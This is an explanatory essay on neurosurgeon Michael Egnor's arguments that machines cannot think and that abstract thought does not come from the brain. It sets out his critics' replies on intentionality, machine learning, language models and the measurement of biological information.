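# Critics of Michael Egnor's arguments on minds, information and computation

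## Egnor's claims about minds and machines, and who has answered them

Michael Egnor is an American pediatric neurosurgeon who argues that thinking is not a kind of computation and that human reason does not come from the brain. According to the biography in CMDA's *The Immortal Mind*, the notes to a podcast from the Christian Medical & Dental Associations, he has taught at Stony Brook University in New York since 1991. He runs the neurosurgery residency there and studies blood flow in the brain and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid inside the skull). Most of his writing on the mind appears on two sites of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle organisation that promotes intelligent design: Evolution News, which he joined in 2007, and Mind Matters, which covers natural and artificial intelligence. In a 2024 conversation, Mind Matters' *Exploring the Immaterial Mind*, he estimated that he had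 written about a thousand posts there. He and the journalist Denyse O'Leary wrote the book *The Immortal Mind*. Mind Matters' *Here’s Neurosurgeon Mike Egnor on Sean McDowell’s Show* (2025) gives its publication date as 3 June 2025.

Scientists have answered Egnor since 2007, mostly on their own blogs, and he often writes back. The dispute over minds and machines concerns two of his arguments. He uses an argument about meaning to deny that computers can think, and one about abstract thought to deny that the brain produces the whole mind. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

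### The argument from meaning

In *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can't Think*, Egnor wrote up his remarks at the July 2018 launch of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. He starts from the philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who held that every thought is about something, such as a holiday, politics or the family. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and Egnor also calls it meaning. A thought about rain has intentionality because it is about rain, whether or not the thinker intends to do anything. Egnor says a rock or a pen doesn't have this property.

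In premise form:

1. Every thought is, in itself, about something.
2. No computation is, in itself, about anything.
3. So no thought is a computation.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Most of the dispute is about the words "in itself", because nobody denies that a computer can store a sentence about broccoli, just as a page can. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, the aboutness a thing has without anyone interpreting it, from derived intentionality, the aboutness it has only because minds use or interpret it. Ink on a page has the derived kind. Egnor thinks the same is true of computers, because people put all the meaning in and people take it out. Egnor (2019) compared belief in machine intelligence to the belief that a voice on the telephone belongs to a mind inside the telephone.

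Egnor's case for premise 2 rests on the example of a word processor. The same hardware and software handle "broccoli tastes good" and "broccoli tastes bad", although the sentences have opposite meanings, so he concludes that the computation does not depend on what the sentences mean. He makes the same point about a digital camera, which works the same way whether it photographs a sunny day or a starry night. In 2024 he repeated the word processor argument with sentences about global warming, and added that if computation did have meaning, every new meaning would need its own software.

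Egnor defines computation as the matching of an input to an output by an algorithm (a set of rules), on any material. He calls this matching a Turing machine, though computer scientists use that name for an abstract device that carries out the rules. This mistake doesn't affect the argument. His definition matters more, because under it the two broccoli sentences share a program and differ in both input and output.

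Egnor is attacking computationalism, a form of functionalism. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, is whatever injury brings on and makes a creature pull away. Computationalism adds that what mental states do is a kind of computation. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay hostile to the view, traces it to Hilary Putnam in 1960, Jerry Fodor in 1975 and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1984. William Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?*, which argues that intelligence is probably computable, quotes a blunt version from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1995 that computers had already been thinking for 35 years. None of these people was answering Egnor.

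Egnor calls the view he attacks "computer functionalism" and states it as the claim that computation is thought, and hence that thought is computation. Computationalists hold only that thought is some kind of computation, and most would agree that a word processor computes without thinking. Premise 2 has to cover every possible computation, and a word processor and a camera are a small sample.

Even if the argument works, it would refute computationalism but not materialism, the view that the mind is wholly a matter of physical processes. The philosopher John Searle, who was not writing about Egnor, held that brains cause thoughts and that running a program is never enough to do so. But Egnor also says, following Brentano, that no material object is inherently about anything, and the brain is a material object. Without qualification, that claim rules out the brain as the source of any thought.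 This is hard to reconcile with his view elsewhere that memories and perceptions come from the brain, since a memory of one's mother's face is about one's mother. He could perhaps reply that a living brain is not a mere object in the way a rock is, but he would then have to revise his claim about material objects.

### The argument from abstract thought

By abstract thought Egnor means thought about universals, such as number or mercy, as opposed to particular things. His dog thinks about her dinner, he says, but never about nutrition. Pieced together from his interviews, the argument goes roughly like this:

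1. Abstract thought is immaterial.
2. Matter cannot produce anything immaterial.
3. The brain is matter, so abstract thought does not come from the brain.

Premise 2 is clearest when Egnor talks about evolution. He said in 2024 that the mind cannot have evolved because natural selection works on genes, not ideas.

Egnor has an old argument for premise 1 and a newer one. The old one, which goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, is that numbers are not material things, so the power that grasps them is not material either. This short version is too quick, because a thought need not share the properties of its object (a thought about an elephant isn't large), but Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, have longer versions. Egnor relies much more on evidence from epilepsy and brain surgery. Seizures, and electrodes on the brains of awake patients, can set off movements, perceptions, memories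 and emotions, but he knows of no case in which they set off calculus or logic. He repeated the point in a September 2025 interview (Mind Matters 2025). Whether the clinical record supports him, and whether the absence of such cases would prove much, are questions for neuroscience. He usually adds that the brain does not produce free will either.

Egnor accepts that people need a working brain to reason, but he denies that the brain is sufficient. On his account, a student revising for a mathematics exam uses the brain to stay awake, see the equations, remember them, write them down and care about the result. Only the understanding and the choice to study come from somewhere else. A critic who points out that a blow to the head impairs reasoning therefore hasn't contradicted him. He says the same about Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron spike went through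 his brain. This concession also makes his view harder to test, because ordinary evidence of brain damage is consistent with both his position and his critics'.

Richard Stevens, a fellow of the Bradley Center, has applied the book to machines. In Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (2025), he reasons that if the brain does not produce the whole mind, then an AI system that mimicked a brain would still have no mind. His argument depends on the neuroscience and doesn't use the premise about meaning.

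### Descartes or Aristotle

Egnor is a dualist, meaning he thinks the mind, or part of it, is not physical. His kind of dualism matters because an objection to one kind may not apply to another. In the 17th century, René Descartes held that a human being is made of two substances, a thinking soul and a body that takes up space. The lasting problem for this view is how two such different things could act on each other.

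Hylomorphism, the Aristotelian view, treats a living being as one thing rather than a body plus a separate soul. Every object is matter with a form, and the soul is the form that makes a body alive. The soul gives plants the powers of growth and reproduction. Animals also have sensation and movement, and human beings have intellect and will as well. Aquinas adopted this view and held that intellect and will are not powers of any bodily organ.

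Egnor has recently sided with Aristotle over Descartes. In a December 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he blamed Descartes for the mind–brain problem and said the ancients never had one. In January 2026, in CMDA's *The Immortal Mind* (2026), he presented Descartes's substance dualism as one option and said his own view was closer to Thomistic dualism, his label for the hylomorphic view.

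It is less clear whether he began as a Cartesian. The 2018 essay mentions neither souls nor forms, and a Cartesian could have agreed with it. He says he went from atheism and materialism to Christianity, first tried to read Aquinas around 2004, and couldn't understand him until the philosopher Edward Feser's books explained the metaphysics. He doesn't date that change or describe a Cartesian phase, so critics who attacked Cartesian dualism in 2007 and 2008 may have been attacking a view he held at the time or one he never held.

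Egnor's current position still resembles Descartes's in some ways, though. He gives great weight to the case of Pam Reynolds, a patient who reported watching her own brain operation from the ceiling after surgeons had stopped her heart. Yet he lists sight and hearing among the powers that come from the brain. A soul that sees an operating room without using eyes or brain sounds much more like Descartes's thinking substance than like the form of a body. In 2024 he said that a friend, Bruce Gordon, was gradually converting him to idealism, the view that only minds and their contents ultimately exist. He called idealism the fundamental truth about reality, but kept the Thomist account of reality's structure.

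### The critics

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris, and Steven Novella, a clinical neurologist at Yale, both started answering Egnor in 2007, his first year at Evolution News. They dispute his claim that part of the mind cannot come from the brain. By 2008 Novella was calling it a god-of-the-gaps argument, one that fills a gap in current science with something supernatural. Egnor was still answering the charge in December 2025, when he told an interviewer that materialists fill the gap too, with the promise that an explanation will turn up in ten years or so.

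Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is the critic who answered Egnor's argument from meaning. Mind Matters lists three replies to him by Egnor, and between 2018 and 2020 the subject moved from whether machines can learn, to whether animals can reason, to whether anything in a computer has meaning. *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn’t know how computers work* (Egnor, March 2020) defends the sentence "Computation always lacks meaning in itself", which is nearly identical to premise 2. This literature also includes a separate dispute over how to measure information.

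Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, first replied to Egnor in *Forbes* in February 2009, about evolution. Their later exchanges have covered free will, God and whether science is the only way to know anything. The free will debate bears on the mind because Egnor counts free will among the things the brain cannot produce. Egnor seems to like Coyne as an opponent. Mind Matters' *When a Neurosurgeon and a Biologist Keep On Arguing…* excerpts a June 2022 podcast in which he praised Coyne's candour and remarked that Novella had lately written much less about the mind.

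### After language models

In 2018 Egnor's examples of impressive machines were chess engines and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. His argument has hardly changed since then, although programs can now write essays and hold conversations. In the 2024 conversation, first released that August as Mind Matters' *The Science of Mind*, the host brought up ChatGPT and said it was plainly not a thinking thing. Egnor agreed that it was "plastered together" but did not discuss how it works. He still used the word processor as his example. That example fits a language model less well, because a model will usually reply differently to "global warming is true" than to "global warming is false". Premise 2 could still be true, but it needs a better example.

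Egnor has become more worried about AI. In 2018 he wrote that machines, like cars, would never become malevolent, and that the malevolence is always in the people. By 2024 he was calling AI "extremely dangerous" and an idol that people would end up worshipping. He still held that everything in the machine comes from us, but he now added that we don't always understand what we have put in, so AI will do things that surprise its makers and that they will wrongly credit to the machine.

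*The Immortal Mind* ends with a chapter on AI, and in the January 2026 interview the host asked Egnor whether robots would ever become self-aware. Egnor said no, repeated his definition of computation, and said that a watch doesn't know the time and a volume of Shakespeare doesn't understand the plays. Language models did not come up. But his main reason, which differed from the one he gave in 2018, was that a mind requires a soul, that God creates souls, and that God did not give any to robots. This is no longer an argument about meaning, and it will persuade only people who already share the theology, though even some of them may hesitate. Alan Turing, discussing a similar objection in 1950, asked why God should not be free to give a machine a soul if he saw fit.

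Novella doesn't believe that ChatGPT thinks either. In a May post at The NESS (2026), he described asking it whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer was to walk. When he reworded the question, the answer was to drive, since otherwise the car would not get there. He took the change as a sign that the program is a language algorithm and is not thinking. Because he is judging the program's performance, better answers might change his mind, but they would not change Egnor's conclusion.

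## Whether computers can mean anything or learn anything

### One program, two sentences

Egnor says that "the computation is identical" when someone types "broccoli tastes good" and then "broccoli tastes bad" into a word processor. The program is identical, but its two runs differ in the keystrokes they receive, the numbers they store in memory and the dots they light up on the screen.

Another problem with the example is that a person can use the same brain to think at lunch that broccoli tastes good and at dinner that it tastes bad. If shared machinery showed that a computer is blind to meaning, it would show the same about the brain. Egnor might welcome that result for abstract thought, which he doesn't credit to the brain. But taste is a perception, and he says perceptions do come from the brain.

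Egnor could improve the example by supposing that English speakers had happened to use "good" for bad and "bad" for good. The keystrokes and the numbers in memory would be the same, but the sentences would have swapped meanings. So nothing inside the word processor determines which sentence means that broccoli is good. That is a fair point, but it may also hold for brains. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that two people in matching physical states could mean different things by "water" if different liquids filled their lakes. If Putnam was right, the inside of a head doesn't determine what a thought is about either, and a failure to find meaning inside a computer proves less than Egnor supposes.

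In Mind Matters' *Why “the Mind Is Just a Computation” Is a Fatally Flawed Idea* (2021), Egnor argued that a thought can't be a symbol, because a symbol presupposes what it represents. A map presupposes the city and isn't the city, and he says the pattern on his screen likewise presupposes the thought he is expressing. But computationalists hold that the symbols in a brain stand for things like cities, not for thoughts, and that thinking about a city consists in using such a symbol in the right way. The difference between a symbol and what it represents doesn't count against that view.

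Egnor takes his other argument from John Searle. Searle argued that a big enough wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the steps of WordStar, an old word processor. The wall is therefore running WordStar and, by the same reasoning, any program that a brain might run. If thought were computation, the wall would be thinking. David Chalmers, who wasn't answering Egnor, argued in the 1990s that running a program takes more than one matching sequence of states. WordStar would have done something else if the typist had pressed another key, but the wall's molecules would not have changed to match. This objection seems right, at least in the case of the wall.

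### Maple, the weather and the secretary

Shallit's *Yet More Unsubstantiated Claims by Egnor* (13 March 2020) disputes Egnor's statement that "Computation always lacks meaning in itself". Shallit gives the example of Maple, a program for symbolic mathematics, which returns π²/6 when a user asks for the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. He says nobody could reasonably deny that this answer has meaning. He also asks how short-term weather forecasts could be so accurate if the computations behind them had no meaning. Egnor had also written that a word processor doesn't care about the user's opinion. Shallit replies that a secretary, who has a mind, probably doesn't care what the boss's letters say either.

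Egnor replied that Shallit and the programmer do all the thinking about the sum. He compared the computer to a printed copy of *Hamlet*: Shakespeare understood the line about the state of Denmark, and readers understand it, but the ink and the printing press don't. He said that people take the weather measurements, write the programs and interpret the results, while the computer doesn't know whether it is raining. He then described a helicopter pilot who sees stones roughly spelling SOS on a beach after a storm. He argued that the stones are a call for help if castaways laid them out, but mean nothing if the wind did.

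Much of this dispute is over the word "meaning". Egnor agrees that the π²/6 in Shallit's Maple example means something to anyone who can read it. But he denies that it has original intentionality, because he thinks the marks on the screen would be about nothing without people. Neither the Maple example nor Shallit's comparison with a secretary refutes that. Shallit is right that caring about the letters is irrelevant, but a secretary presumably understands them, and Egnor thinks a word processor doesn't. In his reply, Egnor discusses understanding but doesn't mention the secretary.

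Egnor goes too far in crediting all the thinking to the user and the programmer. A program like Maple can work out results that neither of them has seen. People gave the symbols their meaning and wrote the rules, but in such a case nobody put in the answer. The SOS stones are a poor comparison because stones don't work anything out.

In the weather example, an accurate forecast shows that states of the computer track states of the atmosphere. Tracking is common in nature. The rings of a tree track its age, and in an everyday sense ninety rings mean that the tree is ninety years old. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning, although Egnor says that patterns in nature never have meaning unless a mind caused them. Natural meaning falls short of intentionality because it can't be false. If the tree isn't ninety, the rings didn't mean that it was. A thought about rain can be false,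 and so can a forecast, but Egnor can say that the forecast is false only by the standards of the people who wanted to know about the weather. Anyone who thinks a physical thing can have original intentionality has to explain how it could be wrong when nobody has given it a purpose.

### Physical accounts of aboutness

Several philosophers have tried to explain how a state inside an animal can represent something, though none of them was answering Egnor. Fred Dretske argued that a state represents something when its function is to indicate that thing, and that it can acquire this function through learning. Suppose a bird has an inner state that usually occurs when a certain bitter berry is near. After the bird eats one and gets sick, the state makes it back away. The state now controls the bird's behaviour because of what it indicates. If a harmless berry triggers the state, the state is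 in error even if no one interprets it. Ruth Millikan appeals to evolutionary history. On her theory, a frog's inner state can be about food because similar states helped the frog's ancestors eat and so survive.

If either theory is right, Egnor is wrong that no material object is inherently about anything. Both have well-known problems. One is that it is hard to say whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small dark moving things, since these went together in the frog's past. Another comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact copy of a man. The copy has no history, so on these theories it has no thoughts when it first appears, which many people find hard to believe. Given these problems, the theories compete with Egnor's view but don't refute it. But his argument requires that no computation could have original intentionality,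 and he doesn't argue against a theory of this kind in either his reply to Shallit or his 2021 essay.

Dretske would have sided with Egnor about the word processor, because its designers assigned all its functions. It is less clear that he would have done so about a system that acquires its inner states through training. Egnor has come close to Dretske's view on another subject. Mind Matters quotes him as saying that neural tissue grown in a laboratory cannot have intentionality unless it has sense organs, and that it could then think only about concrete things. So he seems to allow that people could manufacture a material object with thoughts about food or light, provided it had the right connection to its surroundings. A robot with cameras also has a kind of connection to its surroundings. Egnor could answer that living tissue has an animal soul and a robot does not, but then his case against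 the robot would rest on souls rather than on the nature of computation.

Daniel Dennett took the more radical view that nothing has original intentionality. In one of his examples, someone moves a vending machine built to accept American quarters to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Whether its "accept" state now means an American quarter or a Panamanian coin depends on the job people want it to do, and there is no further fact about what it means. Dennett thought the same of human beings, except that their internal states get their jobs from natural selection. If he was right, Egnor's premise that every thought is about something in itself is false, and minds differ from machines only in degree. But most people are more certain that their thoughts are about things than they are of any theory of how natural selection gives states their jobs. Egnor rejects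 Darwinian evolution, so he has no reason to accept Dennett's starting point.

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument on Egnor's side. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages well by following a rulebook, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program consists of formal rules for handling symbols (syntax), and that syntax alone is not enough for meaning (semantics). According to the systems reply, the man is only one part, and the whole system of man, rulebook and room does understand Chinese. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, applies this reply to language models, arguing that looking for meaning among a model's numerical settings is looking at the wrong level, since no single neuron in a brain understands anything either.

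Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that the man and the system he runs in his head might differ in what they understand. Neither side has proved its point. But the reply exposes a gap in Egnor's reasoning when he describes computation without people as merely electrons moving around. A brain can also be described as merely chemicals moving around, and Egnor can't treat that description as complete because he credits the brain with perception and memory.

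William Rapaport has another answer to Searle that Egnor's critics could use, although Rapaport was replying to other philosophers. A computer can hold both words and internal representations of the things they stand for, and Rapaport argues that connecting the two is then more symbol handling within a single system. Egnor would presumably ask what makes those representations about anything, which is Dretske's question again. In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, Rapaport also proposes defining computationalism as the view that cognition is computable, rather than the view that human cognition is computation. Under that definition, an algorithm could produce cognition even if people think by some other means, so showing that human thought isn't computation would not be enough to show that machines can't think.

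### The book, the glove and the banana

The argument over learning began in September 2018, when Egnor described a book whose binding cracks at the pages people consult most, so that the next reader finds those pages more easily. He asked whether the book had learned what its readers needed. It obviously hadn't, and he thinks computers don't learn either.

In *I Did Warn You*, on Freethought Blogs, Shallit objected that a computer processes information while a book only stores it. A computer carries out the instructions in its software, but a book's instructions have to be carried out by the reader. He added that a real computer must be able to compare values and use the result to determine its next step, which programmers call conditional branching. He noted that people called the HP-35, which could do trigonometry, a calculator and not a computer. These points distinguish computers from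 books, but they don't show that computers learn, since a payroll program also uses conditional branching and doesn't learn. Shallit's stronger objection draws on Egnor's concession that repeated use of a machine learning program reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others. Shallit says human learning works in just this way.

In Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, Egnor answered that he had chosen a crude device on purpose. As a boy, he oiled a new baseball glove and wore it, even to bed, until it took the shape of his hand and the ball. One could say that the glove "learned" those shapes, but only as a metaphor. He says the same principle applies to computers, but is harder to see because they are more complicated.

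What engineers call machine learning differs from this in a way that can be measured. They build a program with many adjustable numbers and let examples set them. Antikythera's *Learning* describes a network that detects bananas. Its trainers collect pictures, some of bananas and some of other things, and label each one. The network guesses, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce its mistakes. If there are N pictures, x₁ to x_N, with correct labels y₁ to y_N, and w stands for all the adjustable numbers, training looks for a w that makes the average error small:

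(1/N) × [error(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + error(f(x_N, w), y_N)]

Here f(x, w) is the network's prediction for picture x. A low average doesn't show much by itself, because a program that merely stored the training pictures with their labels would score perfectly on them. So engineers hold some pictures back and test the network on those. If it can identify bananas in photographs that weren't used in training, it has picked up something that holds beyond its examples.

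The book fails this test because its cracks help only with pages that people have already opened. The glove is less clear-cut, since a glove shaped by one baseball will catch another, which is a small success on a new case. But baseballs are all nearly the same, and the glove has the same shape whatever it catches. The banana detector has to give different answers to pictures that differ in thousands of ways. The difference may be one of degree, but it is large enough that conclusions about the glove can't safely be applied to the detector.

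Egnor could grant all of this and still say that the detector doesn't learn, because he defines learning as the acquisition of new knowledge and reserves knowledge for creatures with minds. On that definition, a machine without a mind can't learn, however well it performs. But then the claim that machines can't learn depends on the claim that they have no minds, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. The essay *Learning and Feeling* takes the opposite view, that a thing can learn without feeling anything, as slime moulds perhaps do. Information Age reported a more demanding case against machine learning by Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues. Their standard, based on how teachers have tested mathematics students since Euclid, requires a justification as well as the right answers. Unlike Egnor's definition, it is a test that a machine could pass or fail.

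Egnor later wrote that brains don't learn either. Mind Matters summarises him as saying both that only minds learn and that learning belongs to human beings as a whole, not to their organs. Smit and Hacker (2026) make a fuller case for the second claim in *The Mereological Fallacy*, without reference to Egnor. They argue that people think and brains don't, just as aeroplanes fly and jet engines don't, even though an aeroplane can't fly without its engine. This is a reasonable point about language, but it gives Egnor little help in arguing that machines can't learn. A robot isn't an organ, so the rule that only whole beings learn doesn't exclude it. Nor does the analogy suggest that thinking is non-physical, since aeroplanes fly by purely physical means. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Egnor's claim that only minds learn, because a mind isn't a whole human being any more than a brain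 is.

### What language models do with "lie"

In his 2020 reply, Egnor used the example of the word "lie", which can mean to recline or to tell a falsehood. He wrote that the word is the same pattern of electrons to a computer either way, so a computer can't tell the meanings apart by itself. He added that programmers can make a word processor respond to the context, but that people have then put in the meaning.

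This is no longer true of the best-known programs. A language model is a machine learning system trained on huge amounts of text, chiefly by predicting what comes next. It starts with the same list of numbers for "lie" in "lie on the sofa" and "lie to the police". Layer by layer, it then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the two lists become different. Although no programmer wrote a rule for "lie", the model will usually treat the first as being about posture and the second as being about honesty.

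Egnor can still reply, correctly, that people wrote all the text. But children also learn the word "lie" from other people, and nobody concludes that a child's understanding of it belongs to her parents. A stronger reply would be that a child has seen people lie down and has told lies, while a model has only processed text. That is a serious difference, although many models now train on pictures as well. He would then be arguing that meaning requires contact with the world, which a computer could in principle have.

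Shallit thinks some models already understand. In January 2023, answering the economist Gary Smith, he asked ChatGPT what a cow is, whether a cow could fly over the moon, and how the cow in the nursery rhyme did it. The program defined the word, said that cows can't fly and explained that the rhyme isn't meant literally. He concluded that it showed some understanding, and that understanding comes in degrees. A five-year-old, for example, doesn't grasp "duty" as a retired soldier does. In *Yet Another Bad Analysis of AI* (July 2025), he disagreed with Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington, arguing that some language models are intelligent and that many of them think. He complained that people who deny this never offer a test. In his January 2026 post, *Another Bad Critique of AI, in the New York Times*, he mocked an article that called judgment uniquely human, and noted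 that many claims about what machines will never do have turned out false.

These posts are replies to other writers, and they fit Egnor less well because the failed predictions were about performance. Apart from the remark about "lie", Egnor's argument from meaning includes no prediction that computers will fail at anything. Shallit would probably call such a claim untestable and therefore empty. But no agreed test shows that a person's thought about rain is about rain, and Shallit surely doesn't doubt that his own thoughts are about things. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees with three critics of AI consciousness that intelligent behaviour doesn't show that a system is conscious, though he finds their claim about future systems a stretch. Consciousness isn't the same as meaning, but a similar caution applies to judging by performance whether a computer means anything.

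Shallit and Egnor nearly agree about where a language model's abilities come from, but they disagree about whether the result is a mind. Shallit says it is, and describes it as a representation of pieces of thousands or millions of human minds. Egnor says that everything in the machine comes from humans, and he considers it a kind of book.

### Abstraction and a proof

In May 2019 the argument moved to abstract thought. Egnor had said that no material thing could produce reason. In Freethought Blogs' *yet more ignorance* (2019), Shallit answered that machine learning programs routinely derive general concepts from specific cases. In *Can Animals “Reason”?*, Egnor (2019) replied that "machine learning" is a figure of speech, like "raining cats and dogs", and that thinking about universals requires language, because nobody can think about mercy itself without a word for it.

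The banana detector abstracts in Shallit's sense but not in Egnor's, because it sorts particular pictures without considering what bananas have in common. Mathematics is a harder case for Egnor, who used it as an example of abstract thought. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It concerns any number of points in any arrangement, so it can't be a thought about particular points. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026), reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Unlike the banana detector, the model also justified its answer.

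Egnor could say that the proof is like the ink in *Hamlet*, and that only the mathematicians who read it understood it. The proof itself doesn't rule this out. His remark about language doesn't help him, since language models handle words like "mercy" fluently. To deny that they have language in the full sense, he would have to say that the words mean nothing to them, which repeats the argument from meaning.

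The ink reply also creates a problem for Egnor. If a machine with no thoughts can find a new and correct argument about universals, then finding such arguments doesn't require an immaterial mind. Egnor could no longer cite human success in mathematics as evidence that people have one. He would instead have to show that matter cannot produce the understanding people experience when they follow a proof.

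## How much information a thing contains

### The 2007 challenge

Egnor's dispute with scientists began over evolution, and much of it concerned the word "information". In February 2007 Michael Lemonick, who wrote a science blog for *Time*, criticised a Discovery Institute list of scientists who doubt Darwin. Egnor, who had signed the list, replied in the comments and asked for published evidence that "new information, measured in bits or any appropriate units" can come from random variation and natural selection without an intelligent agent.

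PZ Myers thought Egnor's challenge was easy to meet. In Freethought Blogs' *Dr Michael Egnor challenges evolution!*, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for "gene duplication evolution" and found 2,807 papers. One concerned the mosquito *Culex pipiens* and a gene for an enzyme that many insecticides attack. At least three times, probably within the last 40 years, a duplication had put a susceptible and a resistant version of this gene on the same chromosome. Resistance has drawbacks for the mosquito, and the paper proposed that selection favoured the pair because having both versions reduces them. This is evolution, but it only partly answers Egnor, since both versions probably existed before the duplication joined them. The mutation that first made one of them resistant is closer to what he asked for.

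Novella (2007), in *He May be a Neurosurgeon, but He's No Evolutionary Biologist*, compared evolution to a two-cycle engine in which mutation adds information and natural selection then gives it a specific use. Egnor replied that brain tumours, which also mutate, should, by this reasoning, produce better frontal lobes and better memory. Novella's response in *The Evolutionary Rubes Strike Back* (2007) seems to answer the tumour argument completely. He wrote that selection inside a tumour favours the cells that multiply fastest, whatever happens to the patient.

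By then Egnor was asking "how much biologically relevant information" Darwin's mechanism could generate. Novella accused him of moving the goalposts from how information increases to how much. The accusation isn't quite fair, because the February challenge had already mentioned bits. Egnor made a bigger change by adding the word "relevant", which let him set aside increases his critics could measure.

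In April the blogger Andrew Arensburger wrote to ask Egnor what quantity he had in mind, and printed the exchange in *Getting Information from Creationists Is Like Pulling Teeth* (2007). Egnor said that the best definition was "complex specified information", a concept from the intelligent design theorist William Dembski, but that no one knows how to measure biological information in a meaningful way. He said gene duplication wasn't a significant source of information because it only copies what is already there. He thought people know biological information when they see it, and that measuring it was the Darwinists' job because their theory depends on it. Arensburger objected that Egnor was asking biologists to quantify his intuition. Egnor replied that he had no patience for sophistry, and the correspondence ended.

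Arensburger had the stronger argument. Natural selection needs inherited differences that affect how many offspring a creature leaves, and biologists can study those without measuring how much information has accumulated. Nor can anyone say how much information a process produces without first deciding how to measure it. In February Egnor had let his critics choose the units, but by April he had rejected their choice. He did have a point, though, because the standard units leave out what a gene does.

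### Two measures and a copied gene

In 1948 the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon published a measure of how unpredictable a source of messages is. Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which message a source has sent, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a message, and Σ means the sum over all possible messages. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A source that sends the four letters of DNA equally often has an entropy of 2 bits per letter. If it sends A 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits, because the next letter is easier to guess. Red State Rabble (2007), another blog that answered Egnor, objected that bits belong to computer science and that the unit of heredity is the gene. But a gene is a string of letters, so it is valid to count its bits.

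Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. It doesn't involve probabilities. A million A's in a row have very low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million letters picked at random almost certainly need a program about as long as the string itself. Changing the programming language shifts the figure by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. No general method can compute a string's complexity, but compressing the string gives an upper limit.

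A gene of 1,000 letters, at 2 bits per letter, has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 2,000 bits. Egnor was at least right that if the cell copies the gene, the pair has almost the same complexity, because a program that prints the gene needs only one more instruction to print it again.

Now suppose that 10 letters of the copy change at random. There are C(1000,10), or about 2.6 × 10²³, ways to choose which 10. Each of them can become any of three other letters, which gives another 3¹⁰ possibilities. To say which outcome occurred takes about

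log₂ C(1000,10) + 10 log₂ 3 ≈ 77.8 + 15.8 ≈ 94 bits

A few outcomes have shorter descriptions, such as "the first ten letters all became A". But there are so few short descriptions that fewer than one outcome in a thousand can have one below 83 bits. So copying followed by mutation typically adds about 94 bits, and no intelligent agent has to choose the changes.

This calculation measures only the amount of information. The result is the same whether the changes improve the copy's function or destroy it. It also doesn't show how often a mutated copy turns out to be useful, which is presumably what Egnor wanted to know.

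One of Arensburger's readers had a better reply, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Schneider published in 2000. Some proteins have to find particular places on DNA. Picking out 16 places among 256, for example, takes log₂(256/16) = 4 bits. Schneider compared the letters at the places where the protein binds. Each position supplies from 0 bits, if all four letters are equally common there, to 2 bits, if the letter is always the same. In his simulation, mutation and selection raised the total to roughly the number of bits needed to find the binding places.

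These bits do measure something about function, and they increased without anyone choosing the letters. Dembski objected that Schneider had smuggled the information in. Schneider's program did fix in advance which places the protein had to find, but an insecticide also fixes in advance which mosquitoes will survive. A more serious limit is that the simulation covers only one function, binding to DNA. It shows that selection can build up useful information, but not whether it can build up enough to account for a living cell.

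### Mount Rushmore and Mount Fuji

Shallit later had a similar argument with Robert Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University who works with Egnor at Mind Matters. In August 2014 Marks wrote that "we all agree" that a picture of Mount Rushmore, with its four carved presidents, contains more information than one of Mount Fuji. Shallit disagreed, and on 9 September 2014 he asked Marks for the calculation. In *The Robert Marks Evasion*, Shallit (2021) wrote that he had asked again after three months, six months and then every year for seven years, and had never had a reply.

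Egnor put the question to Marks on a podcast released in December, Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on Specified Complexity and Meaningful Information (Part II)* (2020). Mind Matters re-released the conversation in October 2021, and its *Does Mt Rushmore contain no more information than Mt Fuji?* (2021) has a transcript. Egnor said Shallit claimed that Rushmore has no more information than Fuji, which goes further than asking for a calculation.

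Marks answered that Rushmore obviously has more "meaningful information". It has Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington, he said, while Fuji is "a big chocolate gumdrop". He compared two DVDs with the same number of bytes, one holding the film *Braveheart* and the other random noise. He said they contain the same information in Shannon's sense and "possibly" in Kolmogorov's, but that neither theory measures meaning. He thought Shallit had Shannon's sense in mind. To measure meaning, he recommended a version of specified complexity and a book he had written with Dembski and Winston Ewert. He had now said which kind of information he meant, but he still gave Shallit no figure for either mountain.

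Egnor added that Shallit refutes himself by writing a blog, since a blog contains more information than a blank screen or random typing. A blog does mean more than either, but Shallit wasn't denying that his words have meaning. Random typing would usually have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a blog post of the same length.

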